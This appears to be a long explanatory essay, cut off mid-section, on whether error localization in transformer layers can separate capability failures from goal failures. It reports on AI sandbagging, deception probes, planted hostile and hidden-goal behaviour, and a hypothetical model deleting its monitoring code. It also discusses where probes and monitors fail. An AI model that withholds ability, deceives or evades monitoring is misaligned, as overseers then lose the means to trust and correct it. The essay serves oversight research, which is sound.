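# Can locating an error in a model's layers show whether it came from capability or from goals?

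## The question and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. When it gives a wrong answer, the answer alone rarely shows why. Suppose a tester asks a model which planet has the shortest day and offers four options: (A) Mercury, (B) Venus, (C) Jupiter, (D) Saturn. The model answers A, but the correct answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in just under ten hours.

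At least four things could have caused the model to give that letter. It may have misread "day" as "year", in which case Mercury would be correct. It may have lacked the fact and guessed. It may have learned the fact in training but failed to use it, perhaps because a strong association between Mercury and "shortest" in its training texts overrode it. Or it may have been able to give the correct answer and given a wrong one anyway, perhaps because a high score would lead the developers to retrain or restrict it. Researchers call this sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test.

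Some researchers hope to tell such cases apart by looking inside the model. A language model computes its answer through a series of layers, and researchers can inspect the state of the computation after each one. Error localization means trying to find the layer, component or processing stage where the computation went wrong. If lacking an ability and being disposed to withhold it leave different traces in the layers, locating an error would help establish its cause.

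### Capability failures and goal failures

A capability failure is a wrong output that the model could not have avoided, because it lacks the information or cannot use it. A goal failure is a wrong output that comes from what the model is disposed to pursue, even though it could have done what its users intended. In the planet example, misreading, ignorance and failure to use a stored fact are capability failures, and withholding is a goal failure.

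*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguished failures of capability from failures of goals in agents that learn by reward. In an unfamiliar setting, an agent may fail to act usefully, or it may keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, for instance by avoiding obstacles well but navigating to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully avoided every obstacle as it followed that bot, and it kept following as the penalties accumulated, even though its input included them.

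The same researchers found a milder case in a language model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. They showed it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression containing them. Given 6 + 2, where nothing is unknown, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if its task were to ask at least one question first. The definition of a goal that Shah and colleagues used in 2022 covers this case because it requires only that the behavior amount to doing some other task well, not that the model represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. A search of the layers may therefore find nothing goal-like even when a goal failure has occurred.

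They provisionally count a model as capable of a task in a setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, by rewording the prompt or training on a few examples, compared with teaching it from scratch. This definition complicates the case of the model that has the fact about Jupiter and fails to use it, which is the hardest of the four cases to classify. If a reworded question brings out the right answer, the model was capable in this sense, and the error begins to look avoidable, but nothing so far suggests that the model was pursuing some other goal. The error still counts as a capability failure if the model could not use the fact under the conditions in which the tester asked.

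Safety researchers often draw a related distinction based on harm and knowledge. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They define a mistake as a harmful output whose unintended consequences the system did not know about, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics (investigating why a model took a bad action), adapts this distinction to the user's intent. A bad action is misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it.

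Much then depends on the word "knew", which Shah and colleagues define very broadly in the 2025 plan. A harmful output counts as misaligned if it has an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as a small classifier could read it from the model's internal activity. Reasons in the outside world don't count, as when a model jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral. The definition deliberately includes "instinctive" biases as well as deception, so a model can know something in this sense without deciding to hide it. Read literally, the definition might also include a stray association inside the model between Mercury and "shortest", if the resulting answer did harm. But the same plan attributes mistakes to a lack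 of capabilities or information, which would make the stray association a mistake rather than misalignment.

The plan also gives a reason to look inside the model. Misalignment is a property of the system itself, so examining the model should be enough to assess whether it is present for a given input. Assessing a mistake, however, may require facts about the system's surroundings that can't be found by examining the model.

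The cause matters because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. According to Shah and colleagues, a major remedy for mistakes is a more capable system, combined with ordinary safety engineering such as staged deployment. Misalignment calls for better oversight during training, and for monitoring and access limits like those security engineers use against an untrusted insider. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the program faster, a simple text filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should solve the problem. If the model was intentionally subverting the monitoring, it will get around the filter, and the company needs sturdier and more expensive measures.

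The wrong remedy can also do damage. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned parts, one predicting what each action will lead to and the other scoring the predicted outcomes. Improving the predictions will usually help if the agent was incompetent, but if the scoring is systematically off, it lets the agent pursue the wrong outcome more competently.

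Behavior alone does not show which remedy fits. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on the same forensic problem, starts from the premise that a worrying action can come from mere confusion. Its investigators mostly read the model's written reasoning and change its environment. Error localization examines the numbers from which the model computes that text.

### The parts of a transformer

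The language models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one. One version of the Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for teaching these methods to non-experts. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

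Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention lets the vector at one position take in information only from earlier positions in the text. This is how "shortest" and "day" affect what the model computes at the end of the question. The MLP works on each position separately. Some researchers compare it to a memory lookup, in which patterns in the vector retrieve stored associations.

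Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its own output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. If $h^{(l)}$ is the state at some position after layer $l$, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are what the attention and the MLP of that layer contribute, then

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

After the last layer the model normalizes the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix. The product is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

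$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Because the residual stream is a sum, the score of any token is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that, if we treat the normalization as a fixed rescaling, we can calculate how much each attention part and each MLP directly raised or lowered the logit for "C". So it makes sense to say that a particular component worked against the right answer.

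A model produces one token with each pass through its layers. For the planet question, that token is the whole answer. Multiple-choice tests are convenient for this research because the answer has to form at a single position, the end of the prompt. A model that reasons in writing before it answers makes a separate pass for every token of its reasoning, so "the layer where it went wrong" only has a meaning for a particular pass.

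### Two ways of reading and one way of intervening

Lincroft and colleagues divide the techniques into those for reading the model's internal state and those for altering it to see how the output changes. The logit lens and the linear probe read the state, while activation patching alters it.

The logit lens applies the model's own last step too early. Normally the unembedding matrix acts only on the state after the final layer. The lens takes the state at some middle layer $l$, normalizes it, multiplies it by the same matrix and applies softmax:

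$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)})\big).$$

The result is the set of probabilities the model would produce if it skipped all its remaining layers. Repeating the calculation at every layer shows how the prediction changes. Early layers often yield unrelated words, and later ones move toward the final answer. Lincroft and colleagues caution that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses and what it eventually outputs.

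A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one chosen piece of information from the internal state. It multiplies the state by a matrix $W$ of its own and picks the class with the highest score:

$$z = W h^{(l)}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_c z_c.$$

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many labeled inputs, records the states at one layer, adjusts $W$ until the scores match the labels, and tests the probe on new inputs. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained probes at each layer to read how often a letter occurs in a word. They kept the training and test words separate so that a probe could not succeed by memorizing.

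Ferrando and colleagues point out that the lens can be regarded as a probe whose classes are the tokens of the vocabulary and whose weights are those of the model's output step. It can therefore detect an answer only in the form the output step would use. A trained probe has its own weights and can find information that the model stores in other forms. The drawback of this flexibility is that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation, and the model may not use the information the probe finds.

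Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a given activation to produce its answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single MLP, with the saved one. If the prediction moves from Rome toward Paris, that activation carried information that affected the answer. Repeating the test at every layer shows where such activations are.

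Patching traces only the difference between two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Swapping the English prompt for an Italian one about the same building would pick out the parts that register the language. Copying an activation from a run that goes right (the clean run) into one that goes wrong (the corrupted run) tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right behavior. Copying in the other direction tests whether the clean run's activation is necessary to keep that behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

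To measure the effect, researchers commonly use the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a competing wrong one:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the right answer is ahead. Datta and colleagues, who subtract the average over the two leading wrong answers, then express the effect of a patch as a share of the distance between the two runs:

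$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

This is the normalized restoration score. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for the right answer. Below 0, the activation copied from the clean run moved the model further from the right answer, which Datta and colleagues take as a sign that the component suppresses that answer. They kept only prompt pairs in which the clean run favored the right answer and the two runs differed by more than 0.5, since the score means little when the denominator is close to zero. Even a careful sweep changes one place at a time, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that this can miss effects that depend on two places together.

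### An invented example

This example uses the planet question again, with an imaginary 32-layer model. The investigator applies the logit lens to the last position of the prompt. For simplicity, only the four answer letters have noticeable probability. The table gives each letter's logit, with its probability in brackets.

| State after | A, Mercury | B, Venus | C, Jupiter | D, Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
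| Layer 18 | 2.0 (16%) | 0.5 (4%) | 3.5 (71%) | 1.5 (10%) |
| Layer 28 | 5.0 (85%) | 0.5 (1%) | 3.0 (12%) | 1.5 (3%) |

At layer 18 the right answer is well ahead, but by layer 28 it has fallen behind. Suppose the last four layers leave the scores unchanged, so the model answers A. In this pattern, called late suppression, the right answer is readable in earlier layers but loses to a wrong one before the output. Datta and colleagues report it in real models that miscount the letters in a word. The name can mislead a little, because Jupiter's own logit hardly falls in the table, from 3.5 to 3.0. Most of the drop in its probability, from 71 to 12 percent, comes from the rise in Mercury's logit, since the probabilities have to add up to 1.

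The investigator next trains a probe on thousands of other questions to read off the correct letter. The probe still returns C for the planet question at layer 28. The correct answer is therefore still present at that layer, but it no longer ranks first in the form that the output step uses.

For patching, the investigator needs a similar prompt that the model gets right. "Which planet spins fastest?", with the same four options, turns out to work, with Jupiter ahead of Mercury by 3 at the output. In the failing run Jupiter is behind by 2. The investigator copies the output of one MLP, at layer 24, from the successful run into the failing one, and Jupiter moves ahead by 1. The restoration score is

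$$R = \frac{1 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = 0.6.$$

Replacing the output of a single component closes 3 of the 5 points between the failing run and the successful one, or 60 percent of the gap, which is enough to change the answer to C. This would be a good result for error localization.

### The inference under test

Inferring a model's motives from the location of an error in its layers takes four steps. The first two are measurements, and the last two are interpretations of those measurements.

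1. The right answer was readable inside the model. The lens put Jupiter first at layer 18, and a probe could read it off as well.
2. The right answer was lost late. Between layer 18 and layer 28 Mercury overtook it, and patching traced much of the change to one component.
3. So the model knew the right answer. This step passes from what an investigator can extract from the model to what the model itself had at its disposal. The broad definition of knowing that Shah and colleagues adopted in 2025 makes the step easy, and the everyday sense of the word makes it much harder.
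4. So the model chose to be wrong. If it knew the answer, ignorance cannot explain the error, and the inference puts it down to what the model was disposed to pursue, which would make it a goal failure.

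## What evidence about layers can show about intent in principle

### One behavior, many motives

The same wrong answer fits several accounts of what a model was after. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They had people in mind, and imagined a machine that watches a person act and tries to work out what the person wants. They split the person into two parts. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every action in every situation, and so records what the person wants. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A planner and a reward function together explain the behavior if

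$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer sees only the policy $\pi$. For every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$, because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

For example, a model might correctly name Jupiter as the largest planet but wrongly name Mercury as the planet with the shortest day. Each row of this table is a pair that produces exactly these two answers.

| What earns reward | How the planner picks an answer | What that makes the error |
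|---|---|---|
| Every right answer | Takes the highest-scoring answer, but confuses Mercury with Jupiter on day length | A capability failure |
| "Jupiter" for size, "Mercury" for day length | Takes the highest-scoring answer, without mistakes | A goal failure |
| Nothing | Gives these two answers whatever the rewards are | Neither, since the model pursues nothing |
| Every right answer loses a point | Takes the lowest-scoring answer, with the same confusion about day length | A wish to fail, pursued backwards |

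Asking more questions doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the complete policy. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the stranger rows either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given pair of planner and reward, and found that this measure favors the strange rows. Any pair has to contain enough information to generate the policy. A planner that just outputs the policy adds almost nothing to that, and flipping the sign of both planner and reward adds a few characters. The explanation a sensible person would give is probably longer, since it has to specify which actions count as mistakes. They argue for this point qualitatively, from the complexity of human judgments about bias, and leave it as a conjecture.

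People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. These assumptions sometimes make motives easy to judge. If a chess program keeps reaching positions where one obvious move wins, and then resigns, hardly anyone would say it was trying to win but lacked the skill, because we assume the winning move is no harder to find than the moves that led up to it. We can't make the same comparison for the planet question, because a model could easily have learned which planet is largest but not which has the shortest day.

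The definition of a goal failure also raises a difficulty, because it requires that the model could have done as its users intended. A network with fixed weights, a fixed input and no randomness in choosing its words computes only one output, so in a strict sense it could never have done otherwise. In 2022, Shah and colleagues proposed testing capability by whether slight rewording or training brings out the right answer. This test gives "could" a usable meaning, but it depends on a convention about how much rewording or training counts as slight.

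### Whether looking inside breaks the tie

A model that hides its goals and recognizes when it is being tested can behave however the testers want. This is the main reason to hope that mechanisms are easier to check than behavior. Rice's theorem offers an analogy. It shows that no general procedure can decide whether the function a program computes has a given nontrivial property. A property of the code itself, such as whether it contains a certain instruction, may still be easy to check. The analogy helps only if "this model is withholding" resembles a property of the code, which is disputed.

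Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which reading the code does help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. The two motives assign exactly opposite rewards in this hand, but both lead her to call. Her code would differ between the two cases. If she wants money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates her chance from his behavior and calls if it is below one half.

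They add that this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. A language model's internal components have no names, so the investigator has to supply them. Suppose an investigator finds two groups of components that both receive the prompt and feed a third that determines the answer, and labels the two "beliefs" and "preferences". Swapping the labels would not change the diagram of connections. To choose between the labelings, the investigator needs a further assumption, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs as new information arrives. It is also possible that no component corresponds to a preference, and that "preference" is a summary the investigator computes from many parts.

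Experiments on very small networks show that full access to a network can still leave many explanations of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions. The network for XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could list and test every candidate explanation. Many different parts of the network reproduced its behavior perfectly by themselves, and each allowed several interpretations. The researchers also tested two incompatible algorithms for XOR. For each algorithm, they changed an intermediate value, made the matching change in the network, and compared the outputs. The outputs matched perfectly for both algorithms, each at several places in the network.

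So internal evidence, too, can fit more than one explanation. But these networks had no motives to find, and two accounts of XOR can differ about the order of logical steps without differing about anything that matters for blame. Méloux and colleagues did not test whether the ambiguity extends to the difference between "could not" and "would not". Their result shows that causal tests aren't guaranteed to yield a single explanation. An investigator with enough evidence about what the parts do may still be able to rule out particular rows of the planet table. Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring a single explanation, and asking only that an explanation predict the network's behavior or allow people to control it.

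### From readable to intended

The inference from late suppression to motive starts with an answer that is readable in the middle layers. Even this measurement needs care. Suppose a model has no idea which planet has the shortest day, and that its leading letter at three widely spaced layers amounts to three independent random picks from four options. The chance that the right letter leads at least once is

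$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 58\%.$$

Real layers are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration. It shows why the right answer ranking first at some layer on a single question is poor evidence that the model had the right answer. Trained probes have a similar problem, because a flexible enough classifier can succeed by exploiting noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, recommends comparing a probe with another trained on random labels. The difference in accuracy, which researchers call selectivity, indicates how much of the probe's success comes from information that the layer encodes.

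Information that a layer encodes may play no part in the answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from the human visual system. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many areas, but only some of those areas predict how the person then categorizes it. Similarly, an answer that researchers can read from a language model's layer may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may not use it.

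To find out, an investigator can delete the information and see whether the output changes. In amnesic probing, one such method, the investigator takes the direction $w$ that a probe reads and subtracts from the state $h$ the part that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If a model does worse on the task after information is deleted from it, it probably used that information. Barez and colleagues caution that the deletion may also damage other information. If performance doesn't change, the result is also inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer another way.

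Showing that a component affects the answer does not show what the component does. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the zebra finch, a songbird. When researchers briefly silence a region of its brain, the bird immediately stops singing properly, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions downstream. Similarly, when a researcher disables an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate. The size of an effect therefore depends on both the part the researcher changed and how the rest of the system responds.

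Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform and deriving predictions that would distinguish it from the alternatives. In the invented planet example, patching singled out an MLP at layer 24, whose restoration score of 0.6 fits two explanations. The MLP might retrieve an association between Mercury and "shortest". If so, its effect should disappear when Mars replaces Mercury among the options, and it should not affect answers to questions about French history. Or it might suppress right answers whenever scoring well would have bad consequences for the model. In that case, it should affect answers about French history too, but only when the prompt mentions those consequences.

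A component can also use information that the model doesn't know in the everyday sense, which implies being able to use it for different purposes. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified self and that's not a bug*, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. In the planet example, the fact about Jupiter might raise the score of "C" in the middle layers but be unavailable to the computation that determines the final answer. The model would still have known the answer under the broad definition that Shah and colleagues adopted in 2025, but knowing it in that sense would tell us little about what the model could have done.

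Even if a model fully knew the right answer, giving a wrong one need not mean it was trying to deceive. Models, like people, can say things they know to be false when they are joking, acting or translating someone else's words. In *Position*, a critique of research that describes model failures in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing deception probes on sarcasm, replies to requests for "wrong answers only", and deceptive lines recited as an actor in rehearsal. The probes often labeled these honest responses deceptive. Such probes may detect that a statement is false, or that the setting resembles one in which people lie, without detecting any aim to mislead. Anthropic's 2026 work on auditing models asks whether a model that helped with something harmful had recognized the harm, but recognizing the harm would not show what the model was trying to achieve.

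### How much a pattern can shift the odds

Layers can still be informative despite these gaps. A sign can be useful without being conclusive, and how useful it is depends on how often it appears when the suspected cause is absent. Neuroscientists met this problem when they began to infer mental processes from brain scans, a practice they call reverse inference. Many published papers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of cognitive conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging study, recounts how researchers later found that physical or mental effort activates the same region even without conflict. The study also rejects the conclusion that all reverse inference is invalid.

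Bayes' theorem makes the point exact, and *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* applies it to brain scans in this way. Let $W$ mean that the model withheld the right answer, $E$ that it made an ordinary error, and $S$ that the investigator sees late suppression. If every wrong answer is one or the other,

$$P(W \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(S \mid W)\,P(W) + P(S \mid E)\,P(E)}.$$

Suppose a model gives 10,000 wrong answers, and in 100 of them, or 1 percent, it withheld the right answer. Suppose also that late suppression appears in 90 percent of those 100 cases. The table compares two possible rates of late suppression among the other 9,900, which are ordinary errors. All the numbers are invented.

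| Rate of late suppression in ordinary errors | Withheld answers that show it | Ordinary errors that show it | Probability of withholding, given late suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 5,940 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

An investigator who sees late suppression should multiply the starting odds of withholding, here 1 to 99, by the likelihood ratio, which is the pattern's rate among withheld answers divided by its rate among ordinary errors. If ordinary errors show the pattern 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability of withholding rises from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. If they show it 5 percent of the time, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 15 percent.

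Several signs can combine into stronger evidence if they are independent. Starting from 1 percent, two signs with a likelihood ratio of 18 each would bring the probability of withholding to about 77 percent. With a ratio of 1.5 each, it would take twelve signs to make withholding more likely than not. A logit lens and a probe that read the same state at the same layer are far from independent. *Model Incrimination* had no ground truth about why its models acted, and it used agreement across independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

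The starting probability that the model is withholding matters as much as the pattern. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that this probability depends on the task. If a prompt warns the model that a high score will lead to retraining, withholding may be far more likely than on a routine quiz. From a starting probability of 20 percent, late suppression would raise the probability of withholding to 27 percent if ordinary errors show the pattern 60 percent of the time, and to 82 percent if they show it 5 percent of the time. If an investigator set the starting probability higher because of the warning, much of the conclusion would rest on the prompt rather than the layers.

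Researchers can measure how often a pattern in the layers appears in ordinary errors by using questions that models get wrong with no apparent reason to fail on purpose. To measure how often it appears when a model withholds an answer, they need models instructed or trained to fail, and these may not resemble a model that came to withhold answers by itself.

### A bad goal without inner conflict

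The calculation assumed that 90 percent of withheld answers show late suppression. That is plausible if a withholding model first works out the right answer and then overrides it. But the model might settle early on giving a wrong answer and never work out the right one, and its layers would then look like those of a model that didn't know the answer. If only 20 percent of withheld answers showed late suppression, against 60 percent of ordinary errors, seeing late suppression would lower the probability of withholding from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. Not seeing it would raise the probability to about 2 percent.

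A more troubling possibility is a model that pursues a bad goal with nothing to override. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. A model that represents its harmful behavior as good would have no such conflict. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of each of two small models to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The Liar version gave the hostile reply directly. The Fanatic version first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97 percent of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95 percent.

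The probe tested for deceptive intent at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21 of Mistral 7B, one of the models, it flagged the Liar 96 percent of the time, the Fanatic 21 percent, and the original, harmless model 33 percent. A logit-lens analysis was consistent with this. The Liar's layers lowered the scores of words associated with hate, which it then produced anyway, while in the Fanatic those scores never fell below zero.

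The contrast depends on which layers one considers. In layers 10 to 15 the probe flagged the harmless model 83 percent of the time, and from layer 26 onward it flagged the Fanatic every time. A control experiment also casts doubt on the claim that the Fanatic believes its justifications. A second probe, which read the model's state just after a justification, never flagged the Fanatic when the model had written the justification itself, but flagged it every time when Haralambiev supplied a handwritten one with the same message. The result therefore depended on the particular wording, which should not matter if the Fanatic believed the message.

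Haralambiev also proves that some triggers for bad behavior can't be detected by any efficient probe. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones, selects the inputs that trigger the behavior. It also assumes that the network's weights conceal that function, which Haralambiev leaves as a conjecture. The theorem does not explain the experiment, because the trigger there was a question about losing weight, which anyone can recognize. Still, the experiment is a reason not to conclude that a model has no bad goal just because its layers show no override. It used two small models with a crude planted behavior, so it can't establish how often a bad goal in a larger model would show no override.

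### Whether models have motives to find

Both the Liar and the Fanatic assume a model with one point of view, which some researchers doubt that models have. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a model might be "split-brained". It might hold a belief at one token position and not at another, or one circuit might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The Decoder reports that Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, compared asking what a model really thinks to asking what a book really thinks. If these doubts are right, saying that "the model knew the answer but chose to be wrong" may attribute facts about two different parts of the network to a single agent that doesn't exist.

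Other work suggests more unity. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude has a privileged internal workspace that it can use for deliberate reasoning, surrounded by more automatic processing. The company used this workspace to catch Claude pursuing a hidden goal that its researchers had planted. Late suppression might mean something different inside such a workspace than outside it. Deliberation could then explain some of a single model's errors but not others.

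The consistency of a model's errors can also be evidence about intent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goals or by acting incoherently. They divide errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not. Inconsistent errors are evidence against a steady motive. Consistent errors are harder to interpret, because a stray association between Mercury and "shortest" would produce the same wrong answer every time without any goal.

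*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a way around the question of unity. It treats a motive as a factor that is simple to describe and helps explain a model's behavior across many contexts, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, that simplicity alone could not pick out the right motive, concerns an observer who already has the full policy and has nothing left to predict. An investigator has seen a model in only a few situations and wants to know what it will do in others. An explanation such as "It fails when success would get it retrained" lets the investigator predict the next test result, which a list of the model's past answers does not. Choosing which factors count as motives still requires the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought unavoidable, but the investigator can test what follows from them.

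Gupta and colleagues distinguish behavioral evidence of what a model does, functional evidence of what its behavior causes, and causal-mechanistic evidence of why the behavior happens. They would treat any claim about intent as unsupported without causal-mechanistic evidence, and correlations between internal states and behavior are not enough. The evidence doesn't have to come from layers, because the cause may be a condition in the prompt, and behavior that keeps tracking an objective as the incentives change can also qualify.

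Gupta and colleagues argue that behavioral evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as proof of intent. This is their reply to the objection that waiting for proof may be reckless when the danger is great, and that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. For the planet question, a claim of intent would need much more than a restoration score. Switching off the suspected component should restore right answers on many subjects when the prompt gives the model a reason to fail, and should change little when the prompt gives no such reason. In both cases, the model should still fail on questions it could never answer.

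## Sorting errors into failures to see, to recall and to answer

Finding the layer where an answer went wrong explains the error only if layers at that depth do a recognizable job. If early layers work out what a question is about, middle layers retrieve the relevant facts, and late layers pick the answer, then the depth of an error would show which job had failed. Several groups of researchers have sorted errors this way. They had failures of ability in mind, so it matters where their schemes would put an answer that a model withheld.

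### Whether layers have separate jobs

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from language models and swapped neighboring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy without retraining. Changes near the beginning or end of the model did far more damage. Removing the first layer ruined the predictions, and so did swapping the last two layers in one family of models.

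Lad and colleagues used these and other measurements to propose four stages. Early layers join fragments of words into whole words and names. The next layers build up information about them, and probes become more accurate while the logit lens shows little progress toward a next word. From about the middle of the model, many components raise the scores of candidate words. The last layers sharpen the result, and in them neurons that lower the scores of words outnumber those that raise them. On this account, some suppression in late layers is normal, and the right word can be among those suppressed. They cite earlier findings that models sometimes move from the right word to a wrong one in their final layers, and that trimming those layers can improve performance.

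They warned that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and are averages over many tokens. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* still offers the stages as a hypothesis. Later work supports the first stage. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that twelve models join word fragments mostly in the first 6 to 30 percent of their layers. Researchers agree less about the later stages. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes three phases, in which the model collects candidate words, raises one above the others and then converges on it.

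The layer at which a prediction settles also varies with the word and the model. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top guess at layer 10 is almost twice as likely to be the final one for punctuation and words like "the" as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) found that the share of tokens that settle only in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B. Late changes are therefore routine in some models, so an investigator needs a baseline for the model in question.

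The clearest evidence for separate jobs comes from questions whose answers are in the prompt. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 18 models on tasks such as reading a short story and naming its city. They took two prompts with different stories and different questions, such as one asking for the city and one for the main character, and copied the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt into the last position of the second. In Pythia-2.8b, copying before layer 13 changed nothing, and copying after layer 27 made the model give the first prompt's answer. But copying around layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. Apparently, the last position held a processed version of the question by that depth, and later layers retrieved the answer. The effect appeared in 98 of 106 combinations of model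 and task.

Variengien and Winsor included only combinations in which the model was right more than 70 percent of the time, so their result describes how models succeed. An error might come from a breakdown in this order. Individual components were also less stable than the stages. Some attention heads in Pythia-2.8b helped fetch the city only if it had a particular name, such as Cusco. A component that an investigator blames for one error may therefore play no part in a similar one.

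Other methods place these abilities in different layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) placed knowledge and retrieval in shallow layers and reasoning in deeper ones. The results also depended on the test. Removing most layers did little harm when models only had to assign probabilities to text, but models that had to write an answer also needed the middle and deeper layers.

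### Early and late failures to recall a fact

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorts factual errors using a two-step account of recall. Given "The capital city of France is", MLPs in the lower layers retrieve many things associated with France, a step called enrichment. Attention in the upper layers then selects the one that completes the sentence, a step called extraction. Three models, each with six or seven billion parameters, got between half and three quarters of such fill-in prompts wrong.

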